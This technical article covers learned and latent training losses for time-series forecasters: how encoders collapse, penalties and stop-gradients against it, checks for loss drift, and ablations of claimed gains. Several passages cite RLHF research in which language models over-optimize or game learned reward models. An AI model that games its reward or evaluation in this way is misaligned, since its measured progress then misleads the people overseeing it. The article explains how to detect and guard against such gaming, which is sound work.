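A stop-gradient leaves the encoder trainable, so the target still changes as the encoder changes, but the gradient no longer includes the reduction in loss from making the target easier to predict. The one-number example can be solved exactly for gradient descent with very small steps.

| Gradient through the target | Starting $a$, $b$ | Final $a$, $b$ | Final latent loss |
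|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1, 0 | 0, 0.41 | 0 |
| Stopped | 1, 0 | 1.28, 0.8 | 0.59 |
| Stopped | 1, 2 | 0, 1.73 | 0 |

With the gradient kept, the encoder collapses before the predictor has finished learning. The gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a^2$, so it fades as $a$ shrinks, and $b$ stalls at 0.41, about halfway to the correct value. Stopping the gradient from the same start gives the right forecast and a higher latent loss. (With the gradient stopped, $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant, which fixes where training ends.)

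In the last row, training collapses despite the stop-gradient. The predictor starts out overshooting, and reducing $a$ is one way to correct that. A stop-gradient therefore makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) reach a similar conclusion for classification in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*. They trained networks to match the encoding of an image to a trainable encoding of its label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training accuracy rose and then fell, while the loss kept falling and the label encodings moved closer together. With a stop-gradient and a small linear layer before the comparison, accuracy stayed high and the loss leveled off well above the values it had reached without them.

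Their analysis traces the collapse to samples that the model can't match consistently to one label. If these make up a fraction $r$ of the data, collapse proceeds at roughly $r$ times the speed of ordinary fitting. With $r = 0.05$ it is about twenty times slower, so a run can look normal for a long time before it collapses. Forecasting data probably has a similar effect, because nearly identical histories lead to different futures.

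Yao and colleagues also show that the stop-gradient changes the direction of the updates but not the loss, so a constant encoding still has the lowest possible loss. Training can now come to rest at encodings that keep the classes apart, whereas without the stop-gradient, full collapse is the only resting point in their model for any $r$ above zero. They note that an occasional run can still collapse with the stop-gradient, especially over a very long training time.

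This matches experience with forecasting models. *Latent-Foresight* (2026) trains an encoder and a predictor of future encodings together. Training collapsed without a stop-gradient on the target, and it also collapsed with the stop-gradient when the encodings were not normalized.

*S2S-JEPA* (2026), which forecasts weather weeks ahead, computes its targets with a second encoder whose weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's. In early experiments, the representation still collapsed quickly if the model trained on its own multi-step forecasts from the start. The model now trains on single-step forecasts first.

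De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, predict such outcomes by studying training close to the collapsed point. For each direction of the representation, they compare the force that makes it grow with the force that makes it decay. In the one-number example with a stopped gradient, a very small $a$ grows if $b$ is between 0 and 0.8 and shrinks if $b$ is outside that range. They found that the number of growing directions tracks how many dimensions the representation can develop, and confirmed the predicted boundary on more than 800 configurations with tabular data. The theory covers only early training, so it can't rule out a slow collapse later.

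### Penalizing encodings that don't vary

Another approach is to penalize collapse itself. VICReg, the best-known example, adds one penalty when the standard deviation of any coordinate of the encoding falls below a set value, usually 1, and another when different coordinates are correlated. In the one-number example, a strong enough penalty holds $a$ near 1, so the latent loss can't fall much below 0.36. SIGReg is stricter, because it projects the encodings onto random directions and penalizes any departure from a standard normal distribution, which pushes the encodings to vary equally in every direction.

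These penalties make encodings differ from one another, but the differences need not concern the quantity being forecast. Suppose the encoder can infer the time of day from a window of electricity demand and outputs only that. The encoding varies as much as the penalty requires and is perfectly predictable, so both the latent loss and the penalty can be close to zero. Yet windows from the same time on two different days have the same encoding, even if demand was very different. *S2S-JEPA* guards against a seasonal version of this shortcut by giving the climate averages to the predictor and withholding them from the encoder.

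A representation can also be useful without varying equally in all directions. *UR-JEPA* (Le, 2026) compared SIGReg with a penalty that favors encodings concentrated near a lower-dimensional surface. The two had similar accuracy on several image datasets. With SIGReg, the variance in the strongest of 32 directions was at most 3.6 times that in the weakest. With the other penalty, variance dropped by four to five orders of magnitude after the first 20 to 25 directions. Someone who judged the second encoder by its rank alone might have rejected it despite its similar accuracy.

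Evidence on time series suggests that variance and covariance penalties matter little for forecasts when the model has other safeguards. *CF-JEPA* (2026) removed loss terms one at a time, including these penalties, but kept its moving-average target encoder. Forecast error on the ETT datasets hardly changed, although the regularizing losses did improve classification.

### Reconstructing the observations

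A reconstruction loss ties the representation to data the encoder can't change. *Re-JEPA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a model that tracks hand movements from the electrical activity of muscles. The model predicts the encodings of hidden stretches of the signal, and a decoder must recover the signal's amplitude and phase from those predictions. EIDOS instead applies its grounding loss to a decoding of the target vector, and its forecasting loss keeps the backbone's output informative.

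If the predicted encoding doesn't depend on the signal, the decoder can do no better than the best constant guess for each position. In the one-number example, that guess has an MSE of 1, so a reconstruction with an MSE of 0.36 proves that the prediction still carries information about $y$.

Yang, Chen and colleagues derive a lower limit on the error of any collapsed model. Computing the limit requires only the differences between pairs of independent recordings, with no extra training run. The limit is conservative, and for squared error it equals half the variance. In the example that is 0.5, and the error of 0.36 is still below it.

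The proof requires that the decoder's only information about the signal come from the predicted encoding. Many forecasters subtract the mean of the history window at the start and add it back at the end. The mean therefore reaches the output without passing through the encoding, so a reconstruction could beat the constant guess even after a collapse. For such a model, the test should compare the reconstruction with a guess that also uses the window's mean.

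If the whole training loss can get below the limit, no collapsed model can be the optimum, but training might still stop at one. In an example from the paper, the signal is 1 or −1, the encoder multiplies it by $\theta$, and the decoder multiplies the result by $w$. With $\theta = w = 1$, the reconstruction is perfect. With $\theta = w = 0$, the output is always 0 and the loss is 1/2. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0, so both gradients are zero and gradient descent that starts there never moves. Random starting weights are unlikely to be exactly zero, but the gradients are also tiny nearby, so training can be slow to leave.

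Reconstruction doesn't prevent harmless shrinking either. In the one-number example, a decoder can make up for $a = 0.1$ by multiplying by 10, so the reconstruction error stays at 0.36 while the latent loss drops to 0.0036. The latent loss is still unsafe for comparing checkpoints unless something else fixes the scale.

In the hand-tracking tests, adding reconstruction to latent prediction lowered the angular error by 4.6% for new users, 8.4% for new kinds of movement and 7.0% for both together. Yang, Chen and colleagues caution that they haven't fully verified that the two versions were trained equally. They also haven't yet measured whether their trained model beats the collapse limit. For new users, the error was 7.24 degrees without reconstruction and 6.91 degrees with it, so the version without it evidently hadn't collapsed. Reconstruction probably helps mostly by keeping finer detail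 in the encodings.

Removing the variance and covariance penalties from the full model changed the error by at most 0.11 degrees. Those penalties made up only about 0.1% of the loss, and the moving-average targets remained, so the result doesn't show that reconstruction alone would have been enough.

### A rich encoding can still neglect the forecast

Suppose an encoding has 64 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and only one carries the electricity load that someone wants to forecast. The encoding has full rank and would pass the variance checks above. Forecasting the load perfectly instead of not at all lowers the average latent error by 1/64, or about 0.016. Cutting the error on each of the other 63 coordinates from 0.50 to 0.48 lowers it by slightly more. If the backbone can't do both, the latent loss favors neglecting the load, as the fixed loss did in the earlier example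 where one series filled three of four channels.

Ciang and colleagues show that a constraint against collapse does not change a forecast of a single quantity once the forecasting head is refitted. The constraint controls how the encodings spread out, and a new head can undo any rescaling, though it can't recover information the encoder dropped. *I Act Therefore I Am* notes that even when the encoder keeps all the information, this doesn't determine how the information is organized across the coordinates.

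This may partly explain why latent training helps some forecasters more than others. *Does Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture Pretraining Help Time Series Forecasting?* (2026) applied the same pretraining recipe to linear, attention-based and graph-based backbones and found that its effect depended on the backbone.

A designer can reduce the risk by keeping a fixed-weight direct loss on the series that matters, as EIDOS does. How the loss reaches the backbone also matters, since adding such a loss through a frozen decoder made LatentTSF worse. A designer can avoid that complication by attaching the forecasting head directly to the backbone and comparing the result with a version trained on the direct loss alone.

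## Detecting drift while training runs

Whatever the design of the loss module, someone watching a run has to work out why the loss is falling. The checks below are in the order they are worth adding to a training script. Most of them compare checkpoints, so the script should save a copy of the loss module whenever it saves the backbone. All the checks should use the same validation windows, from data that was used to train neither the backbone nor the loss module. If an outer loop uses the validation stretch to train the loss, the checks need a different stretch.

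### Log the fixed metric beside the loss

After each epoch, the training script should compute MSE and MAE on the validation windows and log them next to the learned loss on the same windows. This requires one set of forecasts, which most scripts already make. Either MSE or MAE should serve as the fixed metric for choosing which checkpoint to keep, whatever the learned loss. The other still helps with diagnosis. For example, if MSE rises while MAE falls, a few errors have probably become very large, or the forecasts have moved from the mean towards the median.

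Researchers have tested this check thoroughly on language models. They often train these models to please a reward model, a network that has learned to score answers roughly as people would. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. They then froze the small models and optimized answers against them. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. When the method was to pick the best of many sampled answers, the gold score followed

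$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance.

The peak depends on the reward model, so there is no universal safe amount of training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the useful amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their units, ten times the data allows about 2.3 more nats of divergence from the original model. If loss modules behave similarly, extra held-back data would delay the peak only a little, and watching for the peak is safer than assuming a safe number of epochs.

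Forecasters can check their models against the observed future, a gold standard that takes no extra work to obtain. Researchers without a gold standard have a harder job and must rely on a second learned judge. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes training a separate scoring model on each half of the human comparisons and optimizing against only one. The two scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the unused model giving the lower score. The paper warns that both models may share the same faults. When they don't, the second model is very informative. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), for example, the reward model used in training rewarded a refusal to answer a harmless question about the health benefits of yogurt, while the held-out model penalized it.

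Direct evidence also supports selecting by the fixed metric. When Kirchdorfer and colleagues tuned the temperature of their softmax weights, the validation metric separated good settings from bad ones after about 100 of 400 epochs. The validation loss didn't separate them clearly.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared a reward model with a gold one every 300 steps, on 2,000 instructions that neither training stage had used. They compared whole distributions of scores because the average misses disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. The equivalent for a forecaster is to log the error for each channel and each part of the horizon, plus the average error over the worst 5% of windows.

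This check catches a loss that has stopped tracking accuracy, but it doesn't identify the reason.

### Split each change in the loss in two

Suppose the learned loss falls from 1.00 to 0.60 between two checkpoints. Scoring the new forecasts with the old module gives 0.95. So 0.05 of the fall comes from better forecasts and 0.35 from the change in the module. In symbols, with $L_\phi(\theta)$ for the loss of backbone $\theta$ under module $\phi$,

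$$L_{\phi_1}(\theta_1) - L_{\phi_2}(\theta_2) = \underbrace{L_{\phi_1}(\theta_1) - L_{\phi_1}(\theta_2)}_{\text{forecasts}} + \underbrace{L_{\phi_1}(\theta_2) - L_{\phi_2}(\theta_2)}_{\text{module}} .$$

Here is one way to get these numbers with two channels and a weight on each.

| | MSE, easy channel | MSE, hard channel | Old weights (0.50, 0.50) | New weights (0.75, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
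| Old forecasts | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| New forecasts | 0.25 | 1.65 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The share of the fall in loss attributed to the forecasts depends on whether the module or the forecasts change first. If the module changes first, the loss goes from 1.00 to 0.80 and then to 0.60, so the forecasts contribute 0.20, or half the fall. If the forecasts change first, they contribute 0.05, or an eighth. The order matters because the backbone got better on the easy channel and worse on the hard one, and the new weights count the easy channel three times as heavily.

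Logging both versions is best, and splitting the change over shorter intervals narrows the gap between them. If the errors and weights both change linearly, splitting each of ten equal steps and adding up the parts gives 0.118 or 0.133 for the forecasts, depending on the order. When the old module is close to the fixed metric, decisions should rest on the version that uses the old module. Here the old weights are equal, so that version's 0.05 is exactly the fall in average MSE.

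The cost is tiny, because the new forecasts already exist and the old module only has to score them. The second version also needs the old forecasts, which are easy to save. The split can catch a moving measure while validation MSE is still falling, before the backbone has suffered from it. It misses gaming of a measure that stays put. With the covariance-weighted loss, the earlier change in errors from (2, −2, 0) to (3, 3, 3) would count entirely as a gain from the forecasts. (The eigenvalue bounds give the size of fall that would rule this out.)

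The split is plain algebra, and a large module share does not prove a fault. Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment*, deliberately change a loss throughout training. A small controller network adjusts the loss parameters and gets a reward when the metric improves on validation data. This cut the test error of an image classifier from 7.51% with the ordinary loss to 6.79%. Perturbing the same parameters with 10% random noise raised it to 8.23%.

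Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, likewise update a reward model at every step while training a language model on mathematics. They train it on correct answers confirmed by a rule-based checker and wrong answers generated for contrast, so it doesn't learn to raise its own scores. They report less reward hacking than with a frozen reward model. In both cases the split would show that the measure moved a lot, but only the fixed metric could show that the movement was useful.

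### Score every saved backbone with every saved module

The split compares two checkpoints. Extending it to all checkpoints gives a table with a row for each backbone and a column for each module. The two runs below use the two-channel example. In Run 1, the error falls from 0.60 to 0.40 on one channel and from 1.40 to 0.85 on the other, while the weight on the easy channel rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Run 2 is the run from the previous table, with a checkpoint added halfway.

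| Backbone from | Run 1, module 10 | Run 1, module 20 | Run 1, module 30 | Run 2, module 10 | Run 2, module 20 | Run 2, module 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Epoch 20 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Epoch 30 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

An ordinary log records only the diagonal, which is each backbone's loss under its own module. Those values are 1.00, 0.84 and 0.60 in both runs. In Run 1, the loss falls by about 37% down every column and hardly changes along the rows, which is the pattern of a true gain. In Run 2, the loss falls by 20% to 37% along the rows, even though the forecasts within a row are the same. The backbone's measured improvement also depends on the module, ranging from 5% under the first to 25% under the last.

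The values also fall from row to row when only the module's scale has shrunk. Dividing each column by its top entry removes this effect, and the columns then agree if the scale was all that changed. In Run 2 they still differ (0.95, 0.86 and 0.75 in the last row), so the weighting changed too. Losses with a penalty term, like uncertainty weighting, can also shift up or down by a constant, which has to be subtracted before dividing. Reward model researchers make similar corrections. Gao and colleagues shift each model's scores so that the starting language model averages zero, and Wolf and colleagues standardize the scores before comparing two reward models.

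Cross-scoring has a published precedent in image generation. A generative adversarial network trains a generator to make fake images and a discriminator to spot them. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) saved 20 generators and 20 discriminators from a single run and tested every generator against every discriminator. Each generator's average success rate at fooling them tracked training progress about as well as a standard image-quality score. When they saved computation by skipping pairings between checkpoints far apart in training, the plain average became useless, but a rating system borrowed from chess still worked.

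Averaging scores over several versions of the loss is riskier with a jointly trained loss than with a GAN discriminator. A discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data, so later versions tend to be better at it, whereas a jointly trained module shifts towards giving the backbone's forecasts a low loss. In Run 2, the average over the three modules falls by 14%, but MSE falls by only 5%. A column for the fixed metric is a better reference than any average of the other columns.

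Twenty checkpoints require 20 sets of forecasts and 400 scorings. With a filter or a matrix, the scorings take little compute, and the table can wait until the end of a run. A backbone that outputs encodings fits only its own encoder, so its predictions have to go through the decoder before another encoder can score them. Cross-scoring also misses any error that no saved module penalizes. For example, if the loss never penalized a constant bias, all the columns could give the same wrong result.

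### Add known errors to the observed values

The observed future can serve as a perfect forecast, so introducing known errors into it and measuring how the loss changes shows which errors a module is insensitive to. A constant bias, a delay, a missed peak and fast noise cover much of what goes wrong in practice. Dividing the loss by the sum of squared errors makes the results comparable across the four.

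Suppose the meter reads 20 kilowatts, followed by 20, 24, 30, 26, 22 and 20. The loss mixes squared errors with squared changes in the error from one hour to the next:

$$L = (1-w)\sum_t e_t^2 + w\sum_t (e_t - e_{t-1})^2 .$$

| Known error | Differences from the observed values | Response at $w=0$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
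| One-hour delay | 0, 4, 6, −4, −4, −2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Missed peak | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Fast noise | 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 3.10 |

If the backbone's errors are mostly a constant bias, joint training on this loss raises $w$. When $w$ reaches 0.9, the loss penalizes bias a tenth as much as it did at the start and fast noise three times as much. The backbone may not have become more biased yet, but the loss now does little to prevent it.

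The test only has to score damaged observations a few times and needs no forecasts, so it can run before training and at every checkpoint. For losses based on absolute errors or an encoder, the response depends on the size of the damage, which should be close to the backbone's typical error. The test also suits encoders because it compares the encodings of a true future and a damaged one. If the encoder has collapsed, all the responses drop to nearly zero. A falling latent loss like the one in EIDOS is much harder to interpret. The test misses any kind of error that nobody thought to add.

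This test follows from the algebra, but language-model evaluation uses similar ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) measures drift by re-scoring a fixed set of reference answers. It distinguishes a scorer that has only changed, as any adaptive scorer does, from one that has collapsed and no longer separates good answers from bad.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applies the same idea to companies that monitor a product with a language model as the judge. If the scores drop, either the product got worse or the judge changed. To tell which, Li has the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items with human labels. Because the items never change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. After a real, unannounced version change, the method detected a changed judge in all 60 test runs and never identified the product as the cause.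 When the judge and product alarms occur close together, Li attributes them to the judge, because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable. The same rule suits a learned loss. Once the loss's responses to known errors have changed, a fall in the loss is hard to interpret until one fixed module has re-scored the forecasts.

Li also tested the common practice of repeating an ordinary 5% significance test whenever a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Someone who compares validation MSE after every epoch and reacts to each rise runs a similar risk. Training two or three times with the module frozen is a sensible precaution because it shows how much validation error varies even when the module stays the same. Known-error responses are less prone to false alarms, since a module without randomness gives the same response to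 the same windows until its parameters change.

### Log the module's scale, smallest gain and weight shares

Some signs of drift are visible in the module's parameters. For a quadratic loss $e^\top A e$, the scale is the average eigenvalue of $A$ and the smallest gain is its smallest eigenvalue. Even at a horizon of 720 steps, an ordinary computer finds all the eigenvalues in about a second, so logging them once per epoch adds almost no time to training.

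Tracking the scale of the learned loss reveals the easiest form of drift, in which the loss module lowers the loss by scaling it down. With plain gradient descent, this also slows the backbone's training, so a run can look converged too soon. Raymond examines this effect in adaptive losses as implicit learning-rate scheduling.

The smallest gain reveals blind directions that the known errors missed, and its eigenvector is the error pattern that the loss penalizes least. Plotting that pattern is often more useful than looking at the gain itself, because someone who knows the data can judge whether the pattern matters. A tiny gain is only a warning, since a reduced-rank matrix did little harm in QDF's experiment.

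The measurements must cover the whole path from forecast error to loss. In CP Loss, shrinking the kernel to zero leaves plain MAE, so the kernel's size can show that the loss has drifted but not that it has stopped responding to forecast errors. An encoder has no single matrix $A$, so the nearest equivalent is measuring how its output responds to a small change in each future value. This takes more computation, and the result holds only near the windows tested.

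For a loss with weights, it helps to log each weight's share $s_i$ of the total and summarize the shares as $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, the effective number of channels. Two equal weights give 2, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 1.6, and weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.02. With hundreds of channels, a steep fall in this number is easier to spot than a change in any one weight.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues plotted the weight shares for all 40 attributes in their face-photograph data. Uncertainty weighting gave a large share to baldness. Test loss for that attribute was lowest at epoch 5 and then rose, while its training loss kept falling. Their softmax method gave the attribute less weight and reached a slightly lower test loss, at epoch 31. This experiment is evidence that the shares are worth watching, although a concentrated weighting can be right when the other channels are mostly noise.

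### Check the rank correlation, especially late in training

Spearman's correlation measures how closely the learned loss and the fixed metric agree in ranking the checkpoints. It is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and it can be computed from values already in the log.

In *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a loss to maximize this correlation. Their method, ReLoss, trains a small network to rank predictions in the same order as the evaluation metric, then freezes it. For image classification, its correlation with accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 95.7% for cross-entropy, the standard loss.

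Yet networks trained on ReLoss alone did worse than networks trained on cross-entropy on two of three datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | ReLoss alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.32 | 93.82 | 94.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.61 | 73.91 | 74.15 |
| ImageNet | 76.5 | 75.9 | 76.8 |

With ReLoss alone, accuracy rose very quickly at first, then improved slowly or got worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that the learned loss is inaccurate for some data points and that training gets stuck there. The correlation they measured may also not hold during training, because they trained ReLoss on random predictions and saved outputs of networks trained with cross-entropy, and a network trained on ReLoss itself can produce quite different outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model's accuracy on old outputs doesn't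 guarantee its accuracy on the outputs that optimization produces.

A low correlation isn't conclusive either. For locating body joints in photographs, MSE had a correlation of only 47% with the metric, but a network trained with it reached an average precision of 70.4. Adding ReLoss, which had a correlation of 86%, raised the average precision to 71.9.

Within a single run, the correlation between the learned loss and validation MSE can stay high long after the two have diverged, because MSE, like almost any loss, falls early in training. Suppose the learned loss falls at each of ten checkpoints while validation MSE goes 1.00, 0.80, 0.66, 0.56, 0.50, 0.46, 0.44, 0.45, 0.47, 0.49. The rank correlation is 0.79 over the whole run but −1 over the last four checkpoints.

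The correlation should therefore cover only recent checkpoints, or the changes between checkpoints. With only four points, two unrelated measures would rank them in exactly opposite orders one time in 24. Several runs with different random seeds make the result more reliable. Plotting the two curves together often works just as well.

Huang, Zhai and colleagues point out that a classifier's predictions are nearly uniform early in training and sharply peaked later, so a loss that fits the metric at one stage may fit it badly at another. It is better to test the loss on the model's current outputs throughout the run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this with a learned reward, recording whether each of 25,600 sampled answers was correct. The reward's expected calibration error, the gap between its probabilities and the true success rate, was 0.074, against 0.141 for a comparison judge.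 The average reward never exceeded the true accuracy, so the language model wasn't producing answers that the reward overrated on average.

### Telling drift from overfitting

Overfitting can also make a training loss fall while validation MSE stalls or rises. You can distinguish this from drift by computing both the learned loss and MSE on the training and validation windows, using the current module and turning off any training-time randomness, such as dropout. The two example runs below start out the same.

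| | Start | After drift | After overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned loss, training data | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learned loss, validation data | 1.05 | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| MSE, training data | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| MSE, validation data | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

Drift makes the learned loss and MSE diverge on both training and held-out data, whereas overfitting makes both measures worse on held-out data than on training data. If the learned loss falls only on the training data and MSE hardly changes on either set, the loss module itself has probably overfitted, for example by learning weights that suit only the errors in the training windows.

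Changes in the figures during the run matter more than their levels. Validation data come later than training data, so a jump in demand between the two periods can raise both validation figures from the first epoch, whereas overfitting builds up as training continues. Drift and overfitting can also make each other worse, as they probably did for the baldness attribute. Logging the errors and weight shares for each channel is the only practical way to see this. The comparison requires one extra set of forecasts on a sample of training windows.

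Once drift has damaged a backbone, repairing the module may not be enough. Wolf and colleagues retrained their reward model over four rounds and tried different starting points for the language model in each. Restarting from the original language model was the most reliable. Models that continued from an over-optimized version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Forecaster training should likewise resume from a checkpoint saved before the drift, or start again with the repaired module frozen.

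| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Learned loss falls, MSE is flat on training and validation data, and the old module finds little gain | The measure has moved | Freeze an earlier module and restart the backbone from before the drift |
| Learned loss falls, MSE rises on both, and the old module also finds a gain | The backbone is gaming a measure that hasn't moved | Add a direct error term with a fixed weight |
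| Every known-error response shrinks by the same factor | The module's scale is falling | Fix the scale or restore the missing log-determinant |
| The response to one known error approaches zero | The loss is becoming blind to that error | Add an anchor that penalizes it, and keep its weight fixed |
| A few channels take most of the weight and their training errors approach zero | Weights are concentrating on easy channels | Put a floor under the variances or cap the shares |
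| Training error falls and validation error rises under both measures | The backbone is overfitting | Stop earlier or regularize the backbone |
| Learned loss falls on training data only, and MSE is flat on both | The module is overfitting | Use fewer module parameters or more data |
| Learned loss rises while validation MSE falls | The module has grown, or adversarial weights have moved to harder channels | Continue training and select by the fixed metric |
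| Rank correlation is high over the whole run but low recently | Both measures fell early and have since diverged | Keep the checkpoint with the best validation metric and apply the two-part split to later ones |

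## Testing a claimed gain in forecast accuracy

Suppose the checks during training found no drift, and the finished backbone has a lower test error than the same backbone trained with MSE. The test metric has no trainable parts, so the forecasts did improve on that test data. But learning the loss may not be the reason, because a new training loss usually changes several things at once. It may replace squared errors with absolute ones, transform the series in a fixed way, and add settings that someone has tuned. Separating these causes takes more training runs.

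### Five runs to compare

All five runs use the same backbone and data.

| Run | Loss that trains the backbone | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | Plain squared error | The usual baseline |
| MAE | Plain absolute error | Measures the effect of changing the error measure |
| Initial module | Module frozen at its starting values | Measures the effect of the module's design without learning |
| Joint | Module trained along with the backbone | Measures the effect of learning, by comparison with the initial module |
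| Final module | Module frozen at the values from the end of the joint run, with a new backbone | Tests whether the learned values are useful in themselves |

The invented results below all have the same headline gain, from an MSE of 0.408 to 0.397, but four different causes.

| Cause of the gain | MSE | MAE | Initial module | Joint | Final module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute errors | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.397 |
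| The module's fixed design | 0.408 | 0.406 | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.397 |
| Better values found by training | 0.408 | 0.406 | 0.405 | 0.397 | 0.397 |
| A loss that changes during training | 0.408 | 0.406 | 0.405 | 0.397 | 0.405 |

A paper that reports only the MSE and joint runs can't distinguish these cases. If the module starts from random values, the initial-module run is a weak control, so the comparison should also include a sensible hand-designed module. For CP Loss, that could be the fixed blurring kernel of the Laplacian pyramid. To test whether each channel needs its own filter, one can shuffle the learned filters among the channels and retrain. If the error doesn't change, the match between filter and channel wasn't important.

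Every run should get the same number of tuning trials, the same random seeds and the same stopping rule. *Halo* (2026) points out that choosing MSE or MAE amounts to assuming a distribution for the errors, and suggests treating the loss as a setting to tune when the right choice is unclear. By that standard, the fair baseline is whichever of the two does better on the validation data.

Some papers do run such controls. Subich and colleagues trained GraphCast further with their new loss, so the extra training could have explained the sharper forecasts. They repeated the same schedule with plain MSE and with MAE. Both versions still smoothed fine detail too much, although MAE helped moderately at scales of 250 to 1,250 km. Extra training therefore doesn't explain the sharper forecasts. *Beyond MSE* (2026) trains one rainfall-forecasting network with MSE, MAE and a quantile loss to isolate the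 effect of the loss.

### CP Loss's results

Zha and colleagues tested CP Loss with four backbones on six datasets. The table gives the percentage fall in test MSE, then in test MAE, when CP Loss replaces MSE as the training loss. Each percentage is calculated from errors averaged over four horizons, from 96 to 720 steps.

| Dataset | iTransformer | TimeMixer | DLinear | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
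| ETTh1 | 2.2 / 2.4 | 1.7 / 3.2 | 6.3 / 6.4 | 2.2 / 4.6 |
| ETTh2 | 1.6 / 1.7 | 3.6 / 2.7 | 13.0 / 9.1 | 5.2 / 4.0 |
| ETTm1 | 2.7 / 4.6 | 1.8 / 4.3 | 1.4 / 2.9 | 5.5 / 5.7 |
| ETTm2 | 2.7 / 3.9 | 1.4 / 2.8 | 8.8 / 9.6 | 2.7 / 2.7 |
| Weather | 2.7 / 3.6 | 0 / 4.0 | 1.2 / 7.7 | 2.3 / 3.5 |
| ECL | 0.6 / 2.2 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 1.3 |

MAE fell in all 24 combinations. MSE fell in 21 and stayed the same in three. With iTransformer on ETTm1, for example, MSE went from 0.408 to 0.397 and MAE from 0.412 to 0.393. The median reductions were 2.2% for MSE and 3.5% for MAE.

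Both metrics are fixed, so a changing measure can't have produced these gains, but their cause is still unclear. CP Loss sums absolute errors, whereas Zha and colleagues describe the baseline as MSE. The paper reports only two of the five runs above, with no MAE run, no run with a frozen filter and no repeated seeds.

The results look like the effect of training on absolute errors. If every error shrank by 4%, MAE would fall by 4% and MSE by nearly 8%, because MSE squares the errors. In the table, MSE never fell by twice as much as MAE, and it fell by more than MAE only on ETTh2. Small errors must therefore have shrunk proportionally more than large ones, as they would if the forecasts moved from the mean of the possible outcomes towards the median. The clearest case is TimeMixer on Weather, where MAE fell from 0.276 to 0.265 and MSE stayed at 0.245. *Multivariate Long-term Time Series Forecasting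 with Fourier Neural Filter* (2025) reports that a forecaster trained on plain absolute error also beat its competitors by more in MAE than in MSE.

### Absolute errors against squared ones

Another experiment compares absolute and squared versions of a penalty added to MSE. Ding and colleagues propose CvLoss, which combines MSE with a penalty on differences between variables' errors. Their theory supports squaring those differences, but the published method takes their absolute values. They compared the two versions on two backbones and two datasets, with everything else unchanged. The squared penalty improved on plain MSE training in five of eight comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one. The absolute penalty beat the squared one in all eight. With the TQNet backbone on ECL, test MSE was 0.165 without a penalty, 0.164 with the squared one and 0.162 with the absolute one.

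The rest of CvLoss squares its errors, so this is only indirect evidence about training on MAE. But together with the pattern in CP Loss's results, it suggests that part of CP Loss's gain comes from using absolute errors. All of it might, since CP Loss reduces to MAE if its filter shrinks to zero. Training the same four backbones on MAE would show how much of the gain comes from the filter. This would take 96 training runs per seed, one for each combination of backbone, dataset and horizon.

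### Comparing losses with each other

Zha and colleagues also compare CP Loss with three other losses, using iTransformer as the forecaster. On ETTm1, CP Loss had an MAE of 0.393, against 0.398 for PS Loss, the next best. On Weather the two were almost equal, at 0.271 and 0.272. They report only MAE for this comparison.

*Patch-wise Structural Loss for Time Series Forecasting* (Kudrat, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced PS Loss, which keeps MSE and adds penalties for errors in correlation, variability or average level within short stretches of the forecast. A fixed rule balances the penalties, so the loss has no trained parameters. The MSE baselines in the two papers agree to three decimals in all 48 averages they share, so the results are directly comparable. PS Loss had the lower MSE in 18 of 24 combinations and CP Loss in five. CP Loss had the lower MAE in 16 and PS Loss in four. Each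 loss did better on the metric closest to its own formula, so which loss is better depends on the metric chosen.

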